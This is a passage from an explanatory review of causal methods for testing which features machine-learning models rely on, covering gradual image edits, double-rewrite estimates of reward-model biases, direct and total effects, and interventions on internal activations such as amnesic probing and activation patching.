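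Whether the effect over a whole class or the effect for an individual input is more useful depends on the decision. Goyal and colleagues prefer effects over a whole class because they better help an engineer judge whether a model is ready to use. Abraham and colleagues think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual input, and answering that requires individual effects.

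### Changing a feature gradually

A feature that matters on average may not matter in a given photograph, because something else may hide or outweigh it. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler therefore study one image at a time. They change the feature in small steps, because comparing only the first and last images can miss an effect. For example, a network that estimates age may shift towards "old" as brown hair turns grey, then back to "young" as the hair turns white, because some young people bleach their hair.

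Their image editor starts from noise and removes it step by step, following a written instruction such as "change the fur color to black". At each step it makes one noise prediction that uses the instruction, e(instruction), and one that doesn't, e(none), and combines them:

e = e(none) + s · [e(instruction) − e(none)].

The number s is the guidance scale. A higher value makes the editor follow the instruction more closely, so raising s from about 1 to 15 produces a series of pictures in which a light-furred dog gradually turns black.

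The network classifies every picture in the series. The *expected property gradient magnitude* is the average size of the slope of its output:

score = (1/n) · Σ |slope of the output at step i|,

where n is the number of pictures. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step. Suppose the probability of "old" in the hair example is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 across five pictures. The two ends are equal, so comparing them gives an effect of zero. The slopes, estimated from neighbouring pictures, are 0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, which gives a score of 0.32. With only two pictures, the score is simply the size of the individual effect.

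An output that varies randomly also gets a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore use a *permutation test*, which shuffles the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and recalculates the score each time. If the output rises smoothly, shuffling puts high values next to low ones, so nearly all the shuffled scores are higher than the original. If the output is random, shuffling makes little difference to the score. A result is significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a score as extreme as the original.

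### Dark cats and light dogs

In their first test, Penzel and Denzler returned to the network from the opening section, which they had trained on dark cats and light dogs. Its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 45.8% on light cats and dark dogs. They also trained a network on light cats and dark dogs, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 48.5% on the reverse pattern. A third network, which they trained on all the photographs and call unbiased, scored between 89% and 93% on every set.

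These accuracies suggest that the biased networks relied on fur colour, but they do not show whether fur colour decided the result for a particular dog. The table shows the scores for one light-furred dog when the editor darkened its fur or its background.

| Network | Score for fur | Prediction flips | Score for background | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
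| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

The unbiased network's score for fur is nearly as high as the others', even though it classified the animal as a dog throughout. The score counts movement in both directions. Over the series of about 90 pictures, a score of 0.011 adds up to a total movement of about 1, which is one complete swing between "dog" and "cat". The unbiased network's score adds up to about 0.9. Since its output never crossed 0.5, it probably rose towards "cat" and fell back, or wavered along the way. The score therefore has to be read together with the curve and with whether the predicted class flips.

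The unbiased network's response to fur is also hard to attribute to a correlation in its training data. Dark fur was slightly less common among its training cats (44%) than among its training dogs (47%), yet darkening the dog raised the score for "cat". Black fur may hide details of a dog's face, or the editor may have changed something besides the fur.

All six results in the table passed the permutation test, including the background score of 0.00006, which adds up to a change of about half a percentage point. Passing the test shows that the output changed in an orderly way, but the change can still be far too small to matter.

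The networks were easier to tell apart when their scores were averaged over many images. Across all the dark-furred cats in the test set, the unbiased network averaged 0.0015, and the biased ones averaged 0.0047 and 0.0031. Penzel and Denzler found the same order for light cats, light dogs and dark dogs, where the biased networks scored between 2.5 and 4 times as high as the unbiased one. On average, only the unbiased network's predictions never flipped.

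They also tested how well the score and six heatmap methods predicted whether changing the fur would change the network's output. For the heatmaps, they based the prediction on how much the map changed between the original and edited photographs. For the two biased networks, the new score was right 84% and 82% of the time, and the best heatmap method was right 68% and 67% of the time. For the unbiased network, all the methods were right about 85% of the time. The comparison gives the new score an advantage, because it is calculated from the network's outputs during the edit, the same outputs it has to predict.

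### Coloured patches next to moles

The second test concerns a known shortcut in medical images. In a public archive of skin photographs, many pictures of harmless moles come from a study of children in which researchers placed large coloured patches beside the mole. A network trained to distinguish moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can use the patch as a sign that the skin is healthy.

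Penzel and Denzler trained four architectures on data in which half of the harmless moles had a patch, and again on data without patches. They then cut out patches and blended them into pictures of melanoma, gradually increasing the patches' opacity. They didn't use an image editor, so they knew exactly which pixels had changed. The table gives the average scores for ten melanomas with five patches each. The last column is for networks trained only on ImageNet.

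| Architecture | Trained with patches | Trained without patches | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.0052 | 0.0000 | 0.0008 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |

For the three convolutional networks trained with patches, adding a patch changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless. The transformer's output also moved toward harmless but still favoured melanoma. Its accuracy depended least on patches, falling by 4 points on test data without them, compared with 6 to 8 points for the others. The edits showed that a coloured patch could make a network miss a cancer, a risk that a hospital might overlook if it saw only these drops in accuracy.

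### Reliance that comes and goes

To track how a classifier's reliance on a feature changes during training, Penzel and Denzler trained eight architectures to classify CelebA faces as young or old. Grey hair is less common among the faces labelled young. They trained each architecture twice, starting once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. Before training and after each of the 100 epochs (passes through the training data), they gradually turned the hair grey in an image of one young person and recorded the score and whether the prediction flipped.

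| Architecture | Average score, pre-trained | Flips in 101 checks | Average score, random start | Flips in 101 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 0.015 | 32 | 0.011 | 49 |
| ResNet18 | 0.020 | 55 | 0.004 | 10 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.012 | 26 | 0.003 | 3 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.014 | 26 | 0.002 | 1 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.032 | 86 | 0.003 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.018 | 42 | 0.002 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.018 | 54 | 0.009 | 55 |
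| SwinT-S | 0.023 | 67 | 0.000 | 0 |

The pre-trained version had the higher score in every architecture. The pre-trained versions were also more accurate, and Penzel and Denzler think this is partly because those versions made better use of correlations such as the one between hair and age. But the two ResNet18 networks differed by only one point in accuracy (85.4% and 84.4%), and the pre-trained one still flipped more than five times as often. The last row is weak evidence about hair, because SwinT-S learned nothing from a random start and ended at 50% accuracy.

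The score also rose and fell sharply from one epoch to the next, even late in training. Both DenseNet121 networks classified the original photograph correctly after every epoch, so someone who checked only that prediction would have thought they were stable. But grey hair changed the pre-trained network's prediction after some epochs and not after others. Testing only the final weights may therefore give a different answer from testing the weights one epoch earlier.

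These results come from a single face. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a second young person, changing the hair colour made almost no difference to the outputs of nearly all the networks. This person differed from the first in several ways, including hair length and visible make-up. Make-up is strongly correlated with the label "young" in CelebA, so it may have outweighed the hair colour, but the researchers did not test this by editing the make-up. Averaging the results for the two faces would have suggested a moderate effect of hair colour that neither face showed.

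### Toy animals on a turntable

For the last test, Penzel and Denzler took new photographs instead of editing pictures. They photographed a toy elephant, a toy giraffe and a toy stegosaurus, each through a full rotation on a turntable. The correct label doesn't change as a toy turns. They then used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, to compare every photograph with ten descriptions of each animal.

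CLIP matched every photograph to the right animal, but the strength of the match depended on the angle. The stegosaurus matched its own descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back, and it matched the other animals' descriptions best near those worst angles. The elephant and the giraffe followed different patterns, and both matched their descriptions best shortly after half a turn, when the giraffe's head was in profile. The researchers also rotated a computer model of a frog, and the match was weakest when the frog was upside down.

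Real photographs avoid the errors of an image editor, but turning a toy changes its outline and which parts are visible, as well as its orientation. The test shows that turning the toy affects CLIP's output, but not which of these changes is responsible.

### Only the features someone has named

In all these experiments, someone first chose a feature to change. This has the advantage that an edit can show that a network does not respond to a feature, whereas a search through the network's activations may find no trace of a feature it never learned. The disadvantage is that an engineer who tests only fur, background and lighting will not learn whether the network responds to a watermark.

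Methods that search for important features can suggest candidate causes, but these may be hard to interpret. Penzel and Denzler applied two such methods to the network trained on dark cats and light dogs, one to find the concepts that mattered most for "cat" and one to describe them in words. The second method described the two most important concepts as "vehicles" and "armor". The word "black" appeared among the terms related to "armor", and "darkness" among those for a third concept with almost no importance. Someone who already suspected fur colour might have recognised it in these terms, and could then have tested it by editing the fur.

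## When an edit changes more than intended

An edit meant to change one feature often changes others. If the classifier's output then changes, any of those differences could be the cause. For example, when style transfer was used to give a cat in a picture the texture of elephant skin, it also put that texture on the background. Similarly, a language model asked to make a film review negative may also correct its spelling.

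### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models. Developers use these models' scores to train chatbots, so they need to know whether a high score reflects helpfulness or something else, such as length. The researchers compared three ways to estimate the effect of an attribute such as positive sentiment:

- **Naive comparison:** subtract the average reward of responses without the attribute from the average reward of responses with it.
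- **Single rewrite:** ask a language model to reverse the attribute in each response and change nothing else, then compare the original with the rewrite.
- **Double rewrite (RATE):** ask the language model to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the attribute, then compare the two rewrites with each other.

Let R(y) be the reward for a response y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). If the original response has the attribute, RATE calculates

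R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

If the original lacks it, RATE calculates

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The estimated effect is the average over all responses. Neither formula uses the reward for the original text. If the language model corrects typos whenever it rewrites something, both texts in the comparison are free of typos, so spelling can't contribute to the difference.

To test this, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with a known effect. The attribute they chose was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. They used GPT-4o to do the rewriting.

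One review started with a vowel, had typos in 30% of its words, and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also removed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the text still had no typos and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers this review's reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests it has no effect. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, but RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

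In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should also be close to zero. They assembled 11 sets of about 9,000 film reviews. In the first set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate rose sharply as the correlation between length and sentiment increased. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's did not drift.

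A third test used the helpfulness of a response, an attribute that ought to have an effect. As the researchers made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the naive estimate of that effect grew, while both rewrite estimates stayed roughly constant. Nobody knows the true effect, so the test can show only that the rewrite estimates are stable.

### Errors that do not cancel

Reber and colleagues proved that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct typos in some texts and not in others, but it must be equally likely to do so whether it is making a text positive or negative.

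The second assumption is that the unintended changes add to the reward separately from everything else:

R = R₁(prompt, W, Z) + R₂(prompt, ξ).

Here W is the attribute of interest, Z stands for features that rewriting never affects, such as the language of the text, and ξ stands for those it may affect, such as spelling. Suppose instead that positive sentiment adds 2 points in a clean text but 1 point in a text full of typos. RATE compares clean texts, so its estimate would be 2 points even for a dataset of badly spelled reviews.

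The first assumption is probably harder to meet. If GPT-4o adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a text positive, and the reward model gives extra points for exclamation marks, RATE will count those points as an effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether the estimate changes as the correlations in the evaluation data change. This check would reveal errors like the uncorrected typos, but it would miss an error that always accompanies the positive version, because that error would shift every estimate by the same amount.

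In one of their examples, a response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite raised it to 0.109. RATE therefore measures a sentiment effect of 0.070 for this response, but the negative version is also probably false, and that may have lowered the reward.

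### How much of length bias is real

Long responses may be more complete or more careful than short ones, so a comparison of average scores can't separate the effect of length from the effects of these other features. Many researchers believe that reward models favour long responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, lists length first among the known biases and describes high scores for long responses "regardless of the actual helpfulness".

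Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the naive comparison showed, but a larger effect of sentiment. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was an attempt to remove length bias and other faults from an earlier model, FsfairX. By RATE's estimate, it reduced length bias by less than the naive comparison suggests, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

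The paper shows eight randomly chosen answers to questions from Reddit, with their rewards before and after GPT-4o rewrote them twice to change their length. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version has the higher reward in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer version has the higher reward in five cases, and the average difference is 0.002. Most of the apparent advantage of length in these examples therefore came from other changes GPT-4o made to the originals, such as tidying them up.

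RATE could also understate the effect of length. One of the eight answers was a series of brief points about the advantages of solid-state drives. GPT-4o expanded the points with explanations, and when it shortened the expanded text, it kept some of those explanations. If second rewrites often fail to restore the original length, the two texts that RATE compares differ less in length than ordinary long and short answers do. There is good evidence that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, but weaker evidence of how much bias remains.

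Researchers still use such comparisons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) measures sensitivity to length by grouping solutions to mathematical problems by length and averaging the rewards in each group. The existing reward models gave lower rewards to longer solutions. Length could be the cause, but longer solutions may also belong to harder problems or contain more mistakes.

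### Direct and total effects

Some unintended changes, such as corrected typos, are accidents of the rewriting. Others occur because the edited attribute would also affect them in the world. In the simulated interviews by Toker and colleagues, changing one nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender influences department in their causal model. The researcher has to decide whether to include such changes, and the choice can greatly affect the result.

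Suppose a model scores job applicants by

output = 0.2A + 0.5B,

where A is the applicant's level of education and B is the seniority of their current job. Suppose also that education leads to promotion, so that in the world

B = 0.8A.

If a researcher raises A by 1 on the application form and leaves B alone, the output rises by 0.2. This is the direct effect. If an applicant really gains a level of education and is promoted as a result, B rises by 0.8 and the output rises by

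0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

This is the total effect, which in linear systems equals the direct coefficient plus the product of the coefficients along the indirect path (*Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data*, 2025).

The direct effect measures how much the model relies on education itself, given the other features on the list. The total effect measures how much an applicant's score would improve with more education. An engineer who mistook the total effect of 0.6 for the model's reliance on education would expect removing that entry to matter three times as much as it does.

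The total effect also depends on why A and B are correlated. Suppose wealthy families give their children both more education and more senior jobs, but education doesn't affect seniority. Then raising an applicant's education leaves B unchanged, and the total effect is only 0.2. Applicants one level apart in education could still differ by 0.6 in their average scores. The direct effect is 0.2 in either case, because it depends only on the model.

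Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives two examples where people want to know the direct effect. In a dispute over hiring discrimination, a court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision if the person had been of another race or sex "and everything else had been the same". The second example is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill indirectly reduces them by preventing pregnancy. The pill's total effect therefore varies with how likely the women in a study are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a more stable biological fact.

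If a model doesn't simply add up its features, the direct effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when A and B are both present, adding A changes the output only if B is present. Pearl calls the effect a *controlled* direct effect if the researcher picks the value of B, and a *natural* direct effect if B keeps the value it had before A changed. Editing only A in an existing input gives the natural effect.

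The same distinction matters when a researcher writes instructions for an editor. Toker and colleagues wanted total effects, so they asked a language model to rewrite job applications while keeping the causes of the changed feature fixed and letting its consequences vary. They describe this instruction as the best of the four they tried, but in their results an instruction to keep every other feature fixed ordered the effects correctly slightly more often (58% of the time, compared with 54%). The language model may have been bad at guessing the consequences. For images, *Causal-Adapter* (2025) calls an edit "causal" if it carries over to related attributes and "non-causal" if it changes only the target. Despite its name, the non-causal edit is the right one for measuring a direct effect.

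### Features that cannot vary alone

Some features are impossible to change without changing something else. A longer response has to contain something the shorter one did not, such as new information, repetition or padding. These might affect a reward model quite differently, so "the effect of length" includes the effect of whatever the editor added.

The wording of the instruction can also define the feature. Reber and colleagues point out that an instruction to make a response more helpful leaves the meaning of "helpful" open, while adding "by including relevant information" specifies what it means. The two instructions are different interventions and could have different effects.

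Some inputs don't have the feature being edited. In one dataset, a chatbot asked whether a user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square, a question with no clear sentiment. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, and the result was a question about folding clothes to be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets in which the feature nearly always makes sense. Their estimate therefore applies only to texts of that kind.

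### Inputs unlike anything in training

An edit can change one feature as intended and still produce an input unlike any in the training data. Frye and colleagues raised this objection to interventional Shapley values. For example, a researcher may replace the weight of a 190 cm tall patient with that of a randomly chosen patient, who happens to weigh 45 kg.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) offers an alternative to random replacement. The new value comes from one of the training examples most similar to the original, judged by the two features that correlate most strongly with the one being replaced. A tall patient's new weight would then tend to come from another tall patient.

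Choosing a replacement value that fits the record's other features makes the edited records more realistic but can hide reliance. If two features are always equal in the training data, the new value will be almost the same as the old one, so the model will seem to rely on neither feature, whichever one it uses. A random replacement would reveal the reliance, but only by creating combinations that never occur in the training data. Which test is better depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the model works or how it will behave on inputs like those it has already received. If the correlation might break after the model goes into use, the unrealistic combinations matter more because the model could then receive them as inputs.

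The process used to edit an image can introduce unintended changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that one common way of converting a photograph into an editable code and back smooths the picture and loses fine detail. A classifier that relies on fur texture might respond to the smoothing, whatever the edit was supposed to change.

Researchers can reduce this problem as RATE does, by comparing two pictures that have both been through the editor, one with the feature changed and one reconstructed with no change requested. In the bathroom and shower experiment by Goyal and colleagues, comparing two generated pictures gave the more accurate estimate, which supports this approach.

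### What a generator can learn from photographs

A generator that has learned from ordinary photographs may also be wrong about how a photograph would look if one feature had been different, even if it perfectly reproduces the distribution of photographs and their labels. Better image quality would not remove this limitation. It follows from the *causal hierarchy theorem*, mentioned in the opening section, by which data from one of Pearl's levels almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved a version of the theorem for images in *Counterfactual Image Editing*. Even a correct causal diagram isn't enough to solve the problem.

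In their example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. A user has a picture of a young man without grey hair and wants to know how he would look if he were old. The chance that he should have grey hair depends on how the world works, and at least three possibilities fit the same data:

- **0%:** age has no effect on hair colour, and something else influences both. Making the man older leaves his hair as it is.
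- **40%:** age affects hair colour, and whether someone is grey when old has nothing to do with whether they were grey when young.
- **25%:** age affects hair colour, and anyone who is grey when young stays grey. Out of 100 young people, 20 are already grey and 40 would be grey if old, so 20 of the other 80 turn grey.

The second and third possibilities have the same causal diagram. Given that diagram, the answer could be anything from 25% to 50%. It is 50% if all 40 grey-haired old people come from the 80 who were not grey when young.

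An editor can also reproduce an unwanted correlation from its training data. In the dataset Pan and Bareinboim describe, the older people tend to be men and the younger ones women. An editor trained on it may turn a woman into a man when the user only wants her to look older. If a classifier's output then changes, the cause could be the change in apparent age or in apparent sex.

The theorem is a greater obstacle to measuring total effects than to measuring direct ones. The total effect of age includes its effect through hair colour, and nobody can tell from the edited picture whether the man's hair should have turned grey. An edit that measures the direct effect should leave hair, sex and expression unchanged, and a researcher can check this by comparing the two pictures.

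### Checking and constraining the edits

Penzel and Denzler therefore recommend looking at the edited images, and report some cases where their own editor failed. People can see a change in hair colour or background, but not the compression settings and camera traces that some image encoders respond to. For text, *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models rate rewrites from 1 to 10 on whether they made the intended change and preserved the rest of the response. This is quicker than reading every pair, but the two models may miss the same details as the model that did the rewriting.

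Reber and colleagues also used a check that can detect unintended changes nobody has noticed. If a rewrite altered only sentiment, a second rewrite that reverses the sentiment should restore the original distribution of rewards. For one dataset of chatbot responses, the distribution shifted, so the rewriting must have changed something else that affected the reward. The check does not show what else changed, and it can miss changes that the second rewrite undoes.

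Pan and Bareinboim's solution is to loosen the requirements on the editor. The user names a *care set*, the features whose behaviour matters. The editor must reproduce the observed data, and its probabilities for the features in the care set must lie within the range that the data and the causal diagram allow. If the care set contains sex and age, an edit that makes a young man older must always leave him male, but it may change his hair and smile in any way. If hair colour is added to the care set, the probability that he has grey hair after the edit must lie between 25% and 50%.

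This is useful for someone who wants a believable picture, but less useful for testing a classifier, because a smile outside the care set could still affect the output. To rule that out, the researcher would have to put every feature the classifier responds to in the care set, but the test is supposed to discover those features.

Another option is to make stronger assumptions about the world. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes one that can make the answer unique when no unmeasured factor influences several features at once. The assumption is that each feature increases steadily with the unmeasured influences on it. Applied loosely to hair, this means the people most prone to greyness when young are also the most prone when old, which makes the answer 25%. Photographs of different people at different ages can't confirm that assumption.

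The theorem's limit applies to generators that learn only from observation, but a generator could also learn from examples of interventions. Penzel and Denzler point out that their editor was trained partly on such examples: synthetic pairs of images showing a scene before and after a change. Another image-editing method produced those pairs, however, so their editor may have learned that method's mistakes. Photographs of real changes, such as the toys on the turntable, avoid that risk, but they can't show a person at two ages with everything else unchanged.

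## Changing the model's internal representations

Anyone who has a model can set its internal activations to chosen values and run the later layers to compute the output. This change is exact, whereas removing a car from a photograph requires deciding what to paint in its place. The main difficulty is knowing what the activations represent.

### What a probe finds and what the output depends on

A probe can show that a layer's activations contain information about a feature, but the output may not depend on that information. Suppose one layer of the bicycle classifier contains two numbers, b and c. b is +1 if the photograph contains a bicycle and −1 if it doesn't, and c is the same for cars. If the last layer uses only b, a probe for cars will be right every time, but changing c will never change the output. Even if the layer didn't contain c, a probe could detect most cars from b, just as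 TCAV can find a direction for colour in activations that record only orientation.

In the networks trained on digits with a bright pixel, probes could identify both the digit and the pixel, whichever one the network mostly followed. Attention patterns can mislead in a similar way. For example, the sign-matching heads predicted the nesting rule for brackets but worked against it.

Some methods search a network's activations for a small set of directions, or concepts, that can reproduce its predictions, but these concepts may not cause the predictions. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) found that, for one classifier of film reviews, the concepts from principal component analysis reproduced 85% of the predictions, but removing one changed that figure by only 0.01 percentage points on average. The concepts may have merely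 correlated with the output, or they may have been redundant, so that the others made up for a missing one. When the researchers trained the concepts to have a large effect, removing one changed the figure by 11 points.

### Removing a feature from the activations

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's internal representations and running the rest of the model without it. The study examined whether BERT uses grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, to predict words. The method has four steps.

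1. **Train a probe.** A linear classifier learns to predict the property from the activations.
2. **Remove what it found.** The researchers project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe used.
3. **Repeat.** They train a new probe on the result, and stop when a probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. **Run the rest of the model.** The reduced activations go into BERT's word-prediction layer, and the researchers measure how often it predicts the right word.

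If accuracy falls, the later part of the model depends on something in the removed directions. But removing hundreds of directions might damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the activations just before the word-prediction layer. Accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
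|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 94% (86%) | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing information about those boundaries from the model's representations did not lower its accuracy. Across the six properties, how accurately a probe detected a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing it affected accuracy, although six is a small sample for such a test.

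The evidence that BERT uses a word's broad part of speech is good, because removing that information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points, but BERT's activations at this layer have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82.

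A result of zero applies only to the part of the model after the intervention, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result can also depend on the task. In the table, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. It fell to 56.2% when they removed information about where phrases end, compared with 57.3% when they removed random directions.

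### When removal damages a correlated feature

The most serious objection to this method is that it can remove more than the intended feature. In the bicycle classifier, the first probe for cars uses c, so the researcher removes c. A second probe can still predict cars from b with 90% accuracy, because 90% of the photographs contain either both a car and a bicycle or neither. Guessing would give only 50%, so the researcher has to remove b as well. The classifier then does no better than chance at detecting bicycles, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it relied on cars.

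Removing two random directions from a large layer would do little damage, so the random control would not reveal the mistake. Elazar and colleagues use another control that could, in which they give the model the true value of the removed property as an extra input and retrain the word-prediction layer. In the bicycle example, the retrained layer would have information only about whether there was a car, so its accuracy would recover to 90% instead of 100%.

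In this test, accuracy recovered fully for the broad part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing information about those relations must have damaged other information too. Even full recovery does not prove the removal was precise, because the retrained layer may use the extra input to make up for other losses.

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, try to prevent the damage by naming the features that should survive. They continue BERT's pretraining with two additional tasks, one for the concept they want to remove and one for a *control concept* they want to keep. The loss is

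L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ L_removed.

The first two terms are BERT's usual tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Because of the minus sign, training changes BERT's weights to make the unwanted concept harder to predict. The researchers then train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered version, and compare their output probabilities on the same texts.

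They tested this on artificial sentences that express a mood, such as one about Sara feeling excited on her way to the gym. Swapping the name and pronouns gives a counterfactual pair, so the researchers could measure the true effect of the person's gender or race on the classifier. They also varied how strongly gender or race correlated with the mood. Each effect in the table is the total change in the probabilities of all the moods. The last column comes from the removal procedure that Elazar and colleagues used, which has no control concepts.

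| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | Removal without controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Almost none | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| | Weak | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| | Stronger | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Race | Almost none | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| | Weak | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| | Stronger | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Removal without controls exaggerated every effect, and in the fourth row it turned an effect close to zero into a very large one. Feder and colleagues suggest that the missing controls were responsible, but the two methods also remove information in different ways, so the table can't establish this. In another of their experiments, on the topics of product and film reviews, adding a second control concept changed the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.19.

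CausaLM has two weaknesses. First, it compares two separately trained classifiers, so it estimates how a classifier would behave if its underlying language model had never contained the concept. The new classifier may have learned to rely on something else, so this is not the same as measuring how much the original classifier relies on the concept. Second, the researcher has to know which correlated features to protect. In the bicycle example, CausaLM would help only a researcher who had already thought to name bicycles as the control concept.

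### Which component carries the effect

*Mediation analysis* keeps all the information in the model and traces its route to the output. It uses the direct and indirect effects that Pearl defined for the contraceptive pill, with part of the network replacing pregnancy as the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used it to study gender stereotypes in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 predicts the next word, but the same procedure works for a classifier.

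After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To find the role of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, the researchers calculated three effects:

- **Total effect:** change "nurse" to "man" and let the whole model respond. The ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, which is an increase of about 93 times the original value.
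- **Direct effect:** change "nurse" to "man", but hold the component at the value it had for "nurse".
- **Indirect effect:** leave "nurse" in the text, but set the component to the value it has for "man".

A large indirect effect shows that changing this component alone is enough to move the output. Researchers often call this step *activation patching*.

Vig and colleagues patched attention heads in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 while it read sentences about two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, followed by "she" or "he". Patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. The researchers had chosen the 10 heads one at a time, always adding the one that increased the effect most. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

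Any fault in the edit also affects the analysis. Changing "nurse" to "man" removes the profession as well as making the gender explicit, and a component may carry either change. Even if the analysis correctly identifies the components that carry the effect, it does not show that the information they carry is about gender.

### Testing a hypothesis about the calculation

An *interchange intervention* also copies activations from one input to another, but it starts from a hypothesis about how the model works. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the method from 2021 onwards. The researcher writes down a simple causal model, guesses which activations correspond to one of its variables, and checks whether swapping those activations has the effect the causal model predicts.

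Take a classifier that judges restaurant reviews. A researcher suspects that it works out whether the adjective is favourable (A = +1 or −1), works out whether the sentence contains a negation (N = −1 if it does, +1 if not), and multiplies them:

sentiment = A × N.

The researcher also suspects that a certain group of neurons stores A. The test then goes as follows.

1. **Choose two inputs.** "The pizza was not delicious" has A = +1 and N = −1, so it is negative. "The pizza was greasy" has A = −1 and N = +1, so it is also negative.
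2. **Work out the prediction.** If the first sentence kept its N but took A from the second, the sentiment would be (−1) × (−1) = +1, or positive.
3. **Swap the activations.** The researcher runs the classifier on the first sentence, but gives the chosen neurons the values they had for the second.
4. **Compare.** The hypothesis passes if the classifier now outputs "positive". The researcher repeats this for many pairs and reports how often the prediction was right.

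Both original sentences are negative, so if the neurons stored the overall sentiment instead of the adjective's, copying them from one sentence to the other would leave the output negative. A high success rate therefore supports the claim that these neurons play the role of A for the kinds of sentence tested. It doesn't rule out other causal models that make the same predictions for those sentences.

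The method also requires researchers to have a hypothesis before they start. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that this requirement makes such approaches poorly suited to discovering unexpected mechanisms.

### Internal states that no input produces

Mediation analysis and interchange interventions both patch a network's activations, so that some come from one input and the rest from another. This combination may never occur in normal use, and the network may respond to it through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

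For example, suppose two neurons, a and b, both equal 1 if a photograph contains a car and 0 if it doesn't, and that they contribute

a × (1 − b)

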